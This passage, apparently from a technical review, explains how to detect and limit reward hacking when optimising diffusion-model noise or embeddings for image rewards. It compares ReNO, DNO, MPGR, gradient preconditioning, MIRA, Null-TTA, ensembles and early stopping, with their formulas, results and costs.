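4. **Find where the scores part.** Look for the point at which the target continues to rise but a held-out score levels off or falls by more than its normal variation. Treat this as a late estimate of when quality peaked, because of the delay in check B above.
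5. **Inspect a blind sample.** Take images from the start of the run and from before and after the parting point. Mix them with some known hacked images, remove the scores and labels, and ask people to compare them with the unoptimised images from the same noise.
6. **Use the reserved judge once.** Run it on new prompts after fixing all the settings. If its verdict leads to another round of tuning, it has become a tuning tool, and the next final test needs a different judge.

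The known hacked images in the fifth step test whether the inspectors can recognise the problem. If the inspectors find no faults in 50 randomly chosen images, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1% at the same confidence, they would have to inspect about 300 images without finding a fault.

Averaging over prompts can hide the iteration at which the held-out score diverges from the reward. If the two diverge at iteration 20 in half of the runs and at iteration 80 in the rest, the average held-out score may look nearly flat between those iterations. The prompts whose scores diverge earliest deserve the closest inspection.

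### Checking a single output in deployment

A service that optimises one image for one user can't use CMMD, FID or diversity scores, and it has no time for a human study. It does have the unoptimised image from the first iteration, which provides a natural baseline for the same prompt and noise. These checks can run on each output:

| Check | Compare the output with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
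| Held-out reward | The unoptimised image's score | Errors it shares with the target |
| Questions about the content | The prompt | Damaged texture or unnatural light |
| Multimodal judge | The unoptimised image, in both orders | Fine artefacts and the judge's own biases |
| Agreement with the input, in restoration | The degraded picture | Invented detail that fits the input |
| Tests of the noise | White Gaussian noise | Ordinary-looking noise that produces a bad image |

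The judge should compare the pair in both orders because some models favour the image shown first and others favour the one shown second. If its choice changes with the order, the result counts as a tie.

The thresholds for these checks come from the protocol. Each additional check adds false alarms. If five independent checks each reject 1% of good images, together they reject 4.9%.

Repeated attempts weaken all of these checks. Suppose that a check misses 5% of hacked images, and the service responds to each failure by optimising again from new noise. If every attempt for a difficult prompt produces a hacked image, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is

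1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A service that retries until an image passes the detector can end up selecting a reward-hacked image that the detector misses, much as a constrained best-of-N system can select unsafe answers that its safety model misses. The service should limit the number of retries, count the failures, and return the unoptimised image when it reaches the limit.

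## Which defences limit reward hacking, and what do they cost?

Defences restrict the noise, the output, the reward or the length of the run to keep the optimiser from spoiling an image, whereas a detector can only reject the image afterwards. Some search methods, such as SES and DAS, have a defence built in. SES freezes the high-frequency noise, and DAS samples from the tilted distribution instead of maximising the reward. Plain gradient ascent has no built-in defence, so researchers have to add one.

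### Keeping the noise at a normal length

ReNO adds this term to the reward:

K(z) = (d − 1) · ln‖z‖ − ½‖z‖²

where d is the number of values in the noise z. Apart from a constant, K is the log-probability density of the length of white Gaussian noise. It peaks at ‖z‖² = d − 1. With 65,536 values the best length is therefore almost exactly 256, and random draws vary around it by about 0.7. Near the peak, K falls by roughly the square of the error, so noise of length 258 loses about 4 points. The term takes almost no time to compute.

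The gradient of the norm regulariser is ((d − 1)/‖z‖² − 1) · z, where z is the noise latent and d is its dimension. This gradient is parallel to z, so the regulariser can only lengthen or shorten the latent. A latent with the letter "A" visible in it can therefore escape any penalty if its norm is √(d − 1).

Eyring and colleagues generated SD-Turbo images from 50 seeds per prompt and found that ReNO lowered the average DINO similarity between the images from 0.770 to 0.712. They suggest that the optimisation adds structure to the noise, which makes different runs less alike. The extra variety may be welcome, but structured noise also leads generators to produce artefacts.

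### Penalising patterns in the noise

DNO's penalty tests more than length. It cuts the noise into m pieces of k numbers each and computes two quantities:

M_1 = ‖average of the pieces‖

M_2 = ‖average of (piece · pieceᵀ) − I‖

Both should be close to zero for white Gaussian noise. Standard inequalities limit the probability of values as large as these:

p_1 = min(1, 2 · exp(−m·M_1² / (2k)))

p_2 = min(1, 2 · exp(−(m/2) · max(√(1 + M_2) − 1 − √(k/m), 0)²))

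The optimiser then maximises r(M(z)) + γ · (ln p_1 + ln p_2), with the bracketed term averaged over random shuffles of the noise. For ordinary noise, p_1 and p_2 are usually both 1, so the penalty is zero until the noise becomes unusual.

Tang and colleagues shuffle the noise because white Gaussian noise remains white Gaussian noise in any order. However, shuffling also removes information about position. Averaged over all shuffles, the published formula gives a latent containing a letter exactly the same penalty as the same numbers in random order. The test can still detect some patterns indirectly. When Tang and colleagues built a latent by repeating one quarter four times, the test rated it as extremely improbable. Repetition makes the mean and variance stray further from their expected values than they would in independent noise, and shuffling doesn't change either one.

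The penalty helped most in the brightness and darkness stress tests. Without it, the noise for the prompt "black duck" became almost impossible under a Gaussian after about 20 steps, when the duck was turning blue. The penalty slightly slowed the rise in reward, but the images matched their prompts better throughout. When the Aesthetic Score was the reward, the penalty had no clear effect on speed and stopped the HPSv2 and PickScore scores from falling.

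Tang and colleagues used γ = 1 for brightness and darkness but 0.1 for the learned rewards, and they recommend tuning γ for each reward and prompt on a few samples. In the darkness experiment, piece sizes of k = 2 and k = 10 worked better than k = 1, which ignores covariance, while k = 100 left too few pieces for a reliable test. Even with tuning, the penalty isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Zhai and colleagues kept it on in their DNO runs, including the one that lost the fly.

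MPGR, a 2025 penalty by Hwang, Kim and Sung, does take position into account by using the Fourier transform. White noise has the same expected power at every frequency, and this is equivalent to having no correlation between different positions. A letter concentrates power in a few frequencies instead. MPGR divides the Fourier coefficients into blocks of B = 16 neighbouring frequencies and penalises

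(1/N) · Σ over blocks of |(sum of the coefficients' sizes) − 0.875 · B|

where N is the number of values in the noise. The constant 0.875 is close to √π/2, the average size of one coefficient. A single very large coefficient can still hide in a block if the others shrink to compensate. Hwang and Sung did find such coefficients in noise that MPGR had regularised.

They also varied the strength of all three penalties while optimising the Aesthetic Score on FLUX-schnell. The unoptimised model had an Aesthetic Score of 5.99 and an HPSv2 of 0.296.

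| Penalty | Aesthetic Score, weight 0.5 | Aesthetic Score, weight 4 | HPSv2, weight 0.5 | HPSv2, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7.19 | 7.23 | 0.271 | 0.289 |
| Mean and covariance | 6.91 | 6.99 | 0.261 | 0.298 |
| Spectral | 7.10 | 7.05 | 0.277 | 0.293 |

The stronger penalties protected the held-out score and barely lowered the target score. Since 4 was the largest weight tested, stronger penalties might do better. The result for the mean and covariance penalty is surprising if that penalty really ignores position. The code may do more than the published formula, or the range of values in the noise may matter more than expected.

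### Reshaping the gradient

With a penalty, optimisation can still make the penalty worse if the reward rises enough to offset it. Gradient preconditioning replaces this trade-off with a fixed rule for choosing the update direction. Hwang and Sung define a set of acceptable arrays and use the one nearest to the reward gradient.

The set uses the Fourier coefficients y of an array. A real array has mirror-image coefficients, so N/2 complex numbers describe it completely. In every block of 16, the coefficients must satisfy

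Σ|y| = (√π/2) · 16 and Σ|y|² = 16

These are the expected values for white Gaussian noise. Together they limit the magnitude of any single coefficient to 2.68. A latent of 65,536 values has 2,048 blocks and therefore 4,096 constraints, which leave most of its degrees of freedom. Ordinary noise lies close to the set of acceptable arrays. In a million random draws, the lowest cosine similarity between a draw and its nearest acceptable array was 0.988.

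The projection works as follows:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the gradient and discard the mirror-image half.
2. Divide the remaining coefficients into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies.
3. In each block, subtract a threshold λ from every coefficient's size and set any negative result to zero.
4. Multiply the results by one factor per block so that both sums are correct, and leave every phase unchanged.
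5. Transform back and pass the result to the Adam optimiser.

The threshold is the solution of

(Σ max(|y| − λ, 0))² / Σ max(|y| − λ, 0)² = (π/4) · 16

The left side falls steadily as λ rises, so sorting the sizes is enough to find the answer without trial and error. For example, in a block with one coefficient of size 10 and fifteen of size 0.5, the projection changes the sizes to 2.68 and 0.77, which reduces the dominant frequency from 20 times the size of the others to 3.5 times.

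Because the phases don't change, the projected gradient always has a positive dot product with the original. A small enough plain step along it therefore still raises the reward. The projection also gives every block the same power, so frequencies with a weak gradient get a larger share of the update.

The method doesn't formally require the latent itself to stay in the set. In the experiments, however, Hwang and Sung projected both the gradient and the latent at every iteration. Their ablation on FLUX-schnell shows that this matters:

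| Version | Aesthetic Score (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 5.99 | 0.2192 | 0.2958 | 0.830 |
| No safeguard | 7.01 | 0.2129 | 0.2679 | 0.408 |
| MPGR's penalty | 7.13 | 0.2195 | 0.2922 | 0.754 |
| Gradient projection only | 8.65 | 0.2176 | 0.2894 | 0.768 |
| Gradient and latent projection | 8.91 | 0.2203 | 0.2986 | 0.855 |

Gradient projection produced 91% of the rise in the target, but on its own it left all three held-out scores below the unoptimised model's. Adding latent projection raised all three above the unoptimised model's. The paper credits preconditioning with preventing reward hacking, but these results suggest that much of the protection comes from latent projection. A run with latent projection alone would show how much.

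Block size also matters. With blocks of 8 to 32, the target score ranged from 8.59 to 9.08 and the held-out scores stayed close to the unoptimised model's. With a single block covering the whole spectrum, the target score reached 7.88, while PickScore fell to 0.2110 and HPSv2 to 0.2623, both lower than with no safeguard. Constraining only the totals for the whole latent therefore gave no measurable protection, and the constraints had to hold within each narrow frequency band.

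On SANA-Sprint, preconditioning raised the Aesthetic Score from 6.79 to 8.16, while ReNO reached 7.61. The two methods had similar held-out scores. The SD-Turbo results are harder to rely on because the unoptimised images had an Aesthetic Score of only 4.19 and an ImageReward of −2.28. Eyring and colleagues measured an Aesthetic Score of 5.65 for the same model on other prompts, so that baseline may be wrong.

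The optimised images still drift. The Inception and Vendi scores showed no sign of diversity collapse, but the FID between optimised and unoptimised images was about 26.5, compared with 14.5 between two unoptimised sets. Hwang and Sung interpret the shift as a genuine improvement. FID can't confirm that because it measures how far the images moved, not whether they improved.

An array can also satisfy the constraints without being noise, because they ignore phase. If all the coefficients were positive real numbers of sizes that the constraints allow, their waves would add up at one position, giving the latent a single value of about 227 while the others would typically be around 0.5. An optimiser that starts from random phases is unlikely to reach this extreme, but milder alignments of phase would also satisfy the constraints.

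At a weight of 4, DNO's penalty limited reward hacking about as well as full preconditioning, judging by their similar PickScore and HPSv2 results. But the target reward, Aesthetic Score, was much lower with the penalty, at 6.99 compared with 8.91 for preconditioning.

### Penalising changes in the output

MIRA tries to restrict the images directly. With z_0 as the original noise, its ideal objective is

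maximise r(image) − β · KL(images from z ‖ images from z_0)

Nobody can compute this Kullback–Leibler divergence for a real generator, so Zhai and colleagues derive a substitute:

1. Two distributions of images can't differ more than the distributions of the complete sampling paths behind them, so the divergence between paths is an upper limit.
2. Each step of a stochastic sampler draws x_t from a Gaussian with mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a path is therefore −Σ‖x_t − μ_t‖² / (2σ_t²).
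3. The score of that Gaussian is −(x_t − μ_t)/σ_t². Substituting it turns the log-probability into −½ · S, where S = Σ σ_t² · ‖score‖².
4. Subtracting the log-probabilities for the two starting noises gives ½(S_0 − S), and β absorbs the factor of ½.

The optimiser therefore maximises r − β(S_0 − S). The inequality in step 1 is rigorous, but the later steps replace the score of the noisy images with that of a single transition, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

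The published algorithm departs further from the derivation, which compares both scores along the same path. The algorithm computes S_0 once, on a separate run from z_0, so S_0 is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The update follows ∇r + β∇S, which favours larger scores along the path, and no term lowers S once it exceeds S_0.

The divergence is also infinite in MIRA's experiments whenever the optimised image differs from the original. The experiments optimise the noise of every sampling step, as DNO does. Fixing all that noise leaves only one possible image, so the two distributions don't overlap. If MIRA optimised only the initial noise and left the later noise random, the distributions over sampling paths would differ only in their first step, and the exact divergence would be ‖μ(z) − μ(z_0)‖² / (2σ²), with μ and σ from that step.

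The support for MIRA therefore comes from evidence that people preferred its images to DNO's on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the reason it works is less clear than the derivation suggests.

MIRA also gives up some of the reward, and the loss depends heavily on the target:

| Target | β | Unoptimised | DNO | MIRA | MIRA's share of DNO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.2 | 5.367 | 9.044 | 5.646 | 8% |
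| PickScore | 0.5 | 20.39 | 25.57 | 21.16 | 15% |
| HPSv2 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.287 | 0.285 | 78% |
| Darkness | 0.8 | 0.087 | 1.044 | 0.894 | 84% |
| Brightness | 1 | −0.123 | 0.945 | 0.805 | 87% |

MIRA retained most of the gain in brightness and darkness but little of the gain in Aesthetic Score or PickScore. Much of the lost gain may have come from exploiting the reward, so retaining little of it isn't necessarily bad. The β settings also span a five-fold range, so each new reward needs its own. In the darkness tests, a larger β lowered the reward and raised the CLIPScore. Zhai and colleagues warn that a low β allows hacking and a high one leaves the reward largely unimproved.

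A variant, MIRA-DPO, works with rewards that have no gradient. It generates images from two noises, uses the reward only to decide which image is better, and applies the pairwise loss with the same score-based term in place of the reward. The only published evidence for it comes from two prompts, one for a pig and one for a rabbit. When the target was a small JPEG file, both animals were still visible after 50 steps, while DNO's images were nearly blank.

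### Small movements and valid noise

Zhai and colleagues argue that restricting the noise can't prevent hacking, but their proof is for a simplified sampler and concerns only the distance between two noises. They also describe DNO as limiting the size of noise updates, but DNO's penalty tests the noise's mean and covariance.

The distance a latent moves doesn't determine whether it still has the statistics of Gaussian noise. Two independent draws of 65,536 values are typically about 362 apart, further than either is from zero, and both produce normal images. A movement of only 20 that traces a letter can result in noise that a Gaussian would practically never produce. Preconditioning allows long movements as long as the noise keeps the right spectrum, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

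Valid noise can still produce a bad image. The optimiser searches the many noise arrays that meet the constraints for one with a high reward, and that one could give a beautiful picture without the fly that the prompt asked for. The constraints can't exclude it because they don't depend on the prompt.

No published experiment compares preconditioning with MIRA directly. Hwang and Sung mainly tested a fast generator and relied on held-out rewards, while most of MIRA's evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.5, GPT-4o and human choices. Running both methods on the "fly" and "white cat" prompts, with judges who didn't know the target, would be more informative than either existing set of results.

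### Optimising a text embedding instead

Another proposal leaves the noise alone. Most text-to-image samplers use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, called the null embedding. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(null) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(null))

where ε is the network's noise estimate and s is a strength setting. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, introduce Null-TTA, which optimises the null embedding during sampling. They argue that text embeddings have a meaningful structure, so the optimiser is less able to raise the reward with meaningless noise patterns.

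At each step, Null-TTA maximises

λ_1 · r(estimated image) − λ_2 · w_t · ‖change in guided estimate‖² − (λ_2/2σ²) · ‖change in embedding‖²

where w_t depends on the noise level. Unlike MIRA's substitute, the second term is an exact divergence between the original and modified versions of the next sampling step. After updating the embedding, the method draws three candidates for the next state and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it also searches over noise.

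With PickScore as the target on Stable Diffusion v1.5, every score improved:

| Method | PickScore (target) | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 0.218 | 0.34 | 5.23 | 0.279 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.87 | 5.38 | 0.289 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.40 | 5.08 | 0.290 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.95 | 5.43 | 0.294 |

The result is strong, but its explanation is weaker. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the null embedding contains 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 in total, while the initial noise has only 16,384. The optimised embedding also need not correspond to any real text.

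The ablation suggests that the penalty on changes to the embedding prevents much of the reward hacking. When Kim and colleagues made this penalty five times weaker, with HPSv2 as the target, held-out ImageReward fell from 0.741 to 0.303, below the unoptimised model's 0.332, and HPSv2 didn't rise. If the text space prevented hacking by itself, weakening the penalty should have lowered ImageReward much less. The default schedule reduces the penalty's weight, λ_2, to zero after 87 of the 100 sampling steps, so the last 13 have no penalty.

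Null-TTA also failed to preserve image quality when the target was a smaller JPEG file. The average file shrank from 81 to 34 kB, but HPSv2 fell from 0.279 to 0.253 and ImageReward from 0.338 to −0.893. DNO scored lower on both, and its average file was slightly smaller. Some loss is expected because an image with less detail takes less space, but a fall this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that Null-TTA prevents reward hacking.

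The four scores for unoptimised SDXL are identical to the JPEG experiment's scores for unoptimised Stable Diffusion v1.5, a much smaller model. This looks like a copying error, so the reported gains over plain SDXL aren't reliable. The study also used only reward models as judges, with no human raters.

### Combining several rewards

An ensemble makes the target itself harder to exploit. Suppose that n reward models measure the same quality, each has errors with standard deviation σ_e, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

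σ_e² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Under the normal model described earlier, if a single reward model's errors vary as much as quality does, half of any gain in reward is a gain in quality. Averaging four reward models with independent errors raises that share to 80%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the share reaches only 62%, and adding more models can never raise it above 67%. Three of ReNO's four rewards are built on CLIP, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

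ReNO compared optimising the CLIP score alone with optimising four rewards together, using the first 50 prompts of each attribute category in T2I-CompBench. Optimising the CLIP score alone raised it by 0.12 and colour accuracy by 9.7 points. With all four rewards, the CLIP score rose by only 0.08, but colour accuracy rose by 21.7 points. The time per image doubled from 10 to 20 seconds, and memory use grew from 10 to 15 GB.

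The rewards in an ensemble also have different scales, so somebody has to choose their weights. An unsuitable reward can make the ensemble worse, as Ma and colleagues found when they averaged ranks on T2I-CompBench. Any reward used for optimisation also can't serve as a held-out check, so a team with five good reward models may do better to optimise against three and keep two for testing.

### Stopping early

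Early stopping is the only defence here that saves compute. Eyring and colleagues limit ReNO to 50 iterations and don't search for the true maximum, because they expect it to be an adversarial image. They also clip the gradient, which limits how far those iterations can move the noise. In their red car example, 10 iterations were enough. However, ReNO returns the image with the highest reward from the whole run, so reward hacking can still influence which image it selects.

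It is hard to know when to stop, because the right number of steps changes with the learning rate, the reward and the prompt, and the reward curve doesn't show it. In the toy example, stopping 10 steps too early or too late lost a quarter of the gain in quality. In MIRA's darkness runs, stopping earlier gave a higher CLIPScore and a lower reward, but no single point was clearly best.

A held-out reward can be used to set the stopping point for each image. The program saves every image, stops when the held-out score has not improved for several iterations, and returns the image that scored highest. This adds one reward evaluation per iteration. It can also stop too late, as it would have with the toy check that peaked at step 40. Because this method uses the held-out score to select the image, the final test needs a different judge.

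### Costs and remaining failures

Most of these defences can work together. ReNO, for instance, combines a length term, an ensemble and an iteration limit.

| Defence | What it constrains | Extra cost | Tuning needed | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length term (ReNO) | Length of the noise | Negligible | One weight | Patterns in noise of normal length |
| Mean and covariance penalty (DNO) | Statistics of the shuffled noise | About 10% more time than the length term | Weight for each reward, piece size | Patterns that shuffling hides |
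| Spectral penalty (MPGR) | Total size of the coefficients in each frequency block | About 2% more time than the length term | One weight | Single strong frequencies |
| Gradient preconditioning with latent projection | Two sums in each frequency block | 0.04% of the run time | Block size | Aligned phases, and valid noise that gives a wrong image |
| MIRA | Size of the scores along the sampling path | About the same run time as DNO, but less reward | Weight for each reward | Changes that leave the size of the scores alone |
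| Null-TTA | Changes to the null embedding and to each sampling step | Repeated updates and three candidates at every step | Weights, schedule, number of updates | Hacking when the penalty is weak or the reward ignores content |
| Reward ensemble | Influence of any one model's errors | Twice the time and 50% more memory in ReNO | Weight for each reward | Errors that the models share |
| Early stopping | Length of the run | None with a fixed limit, but less reward | Stopping point for each setup | Prompts that peak before the limit |
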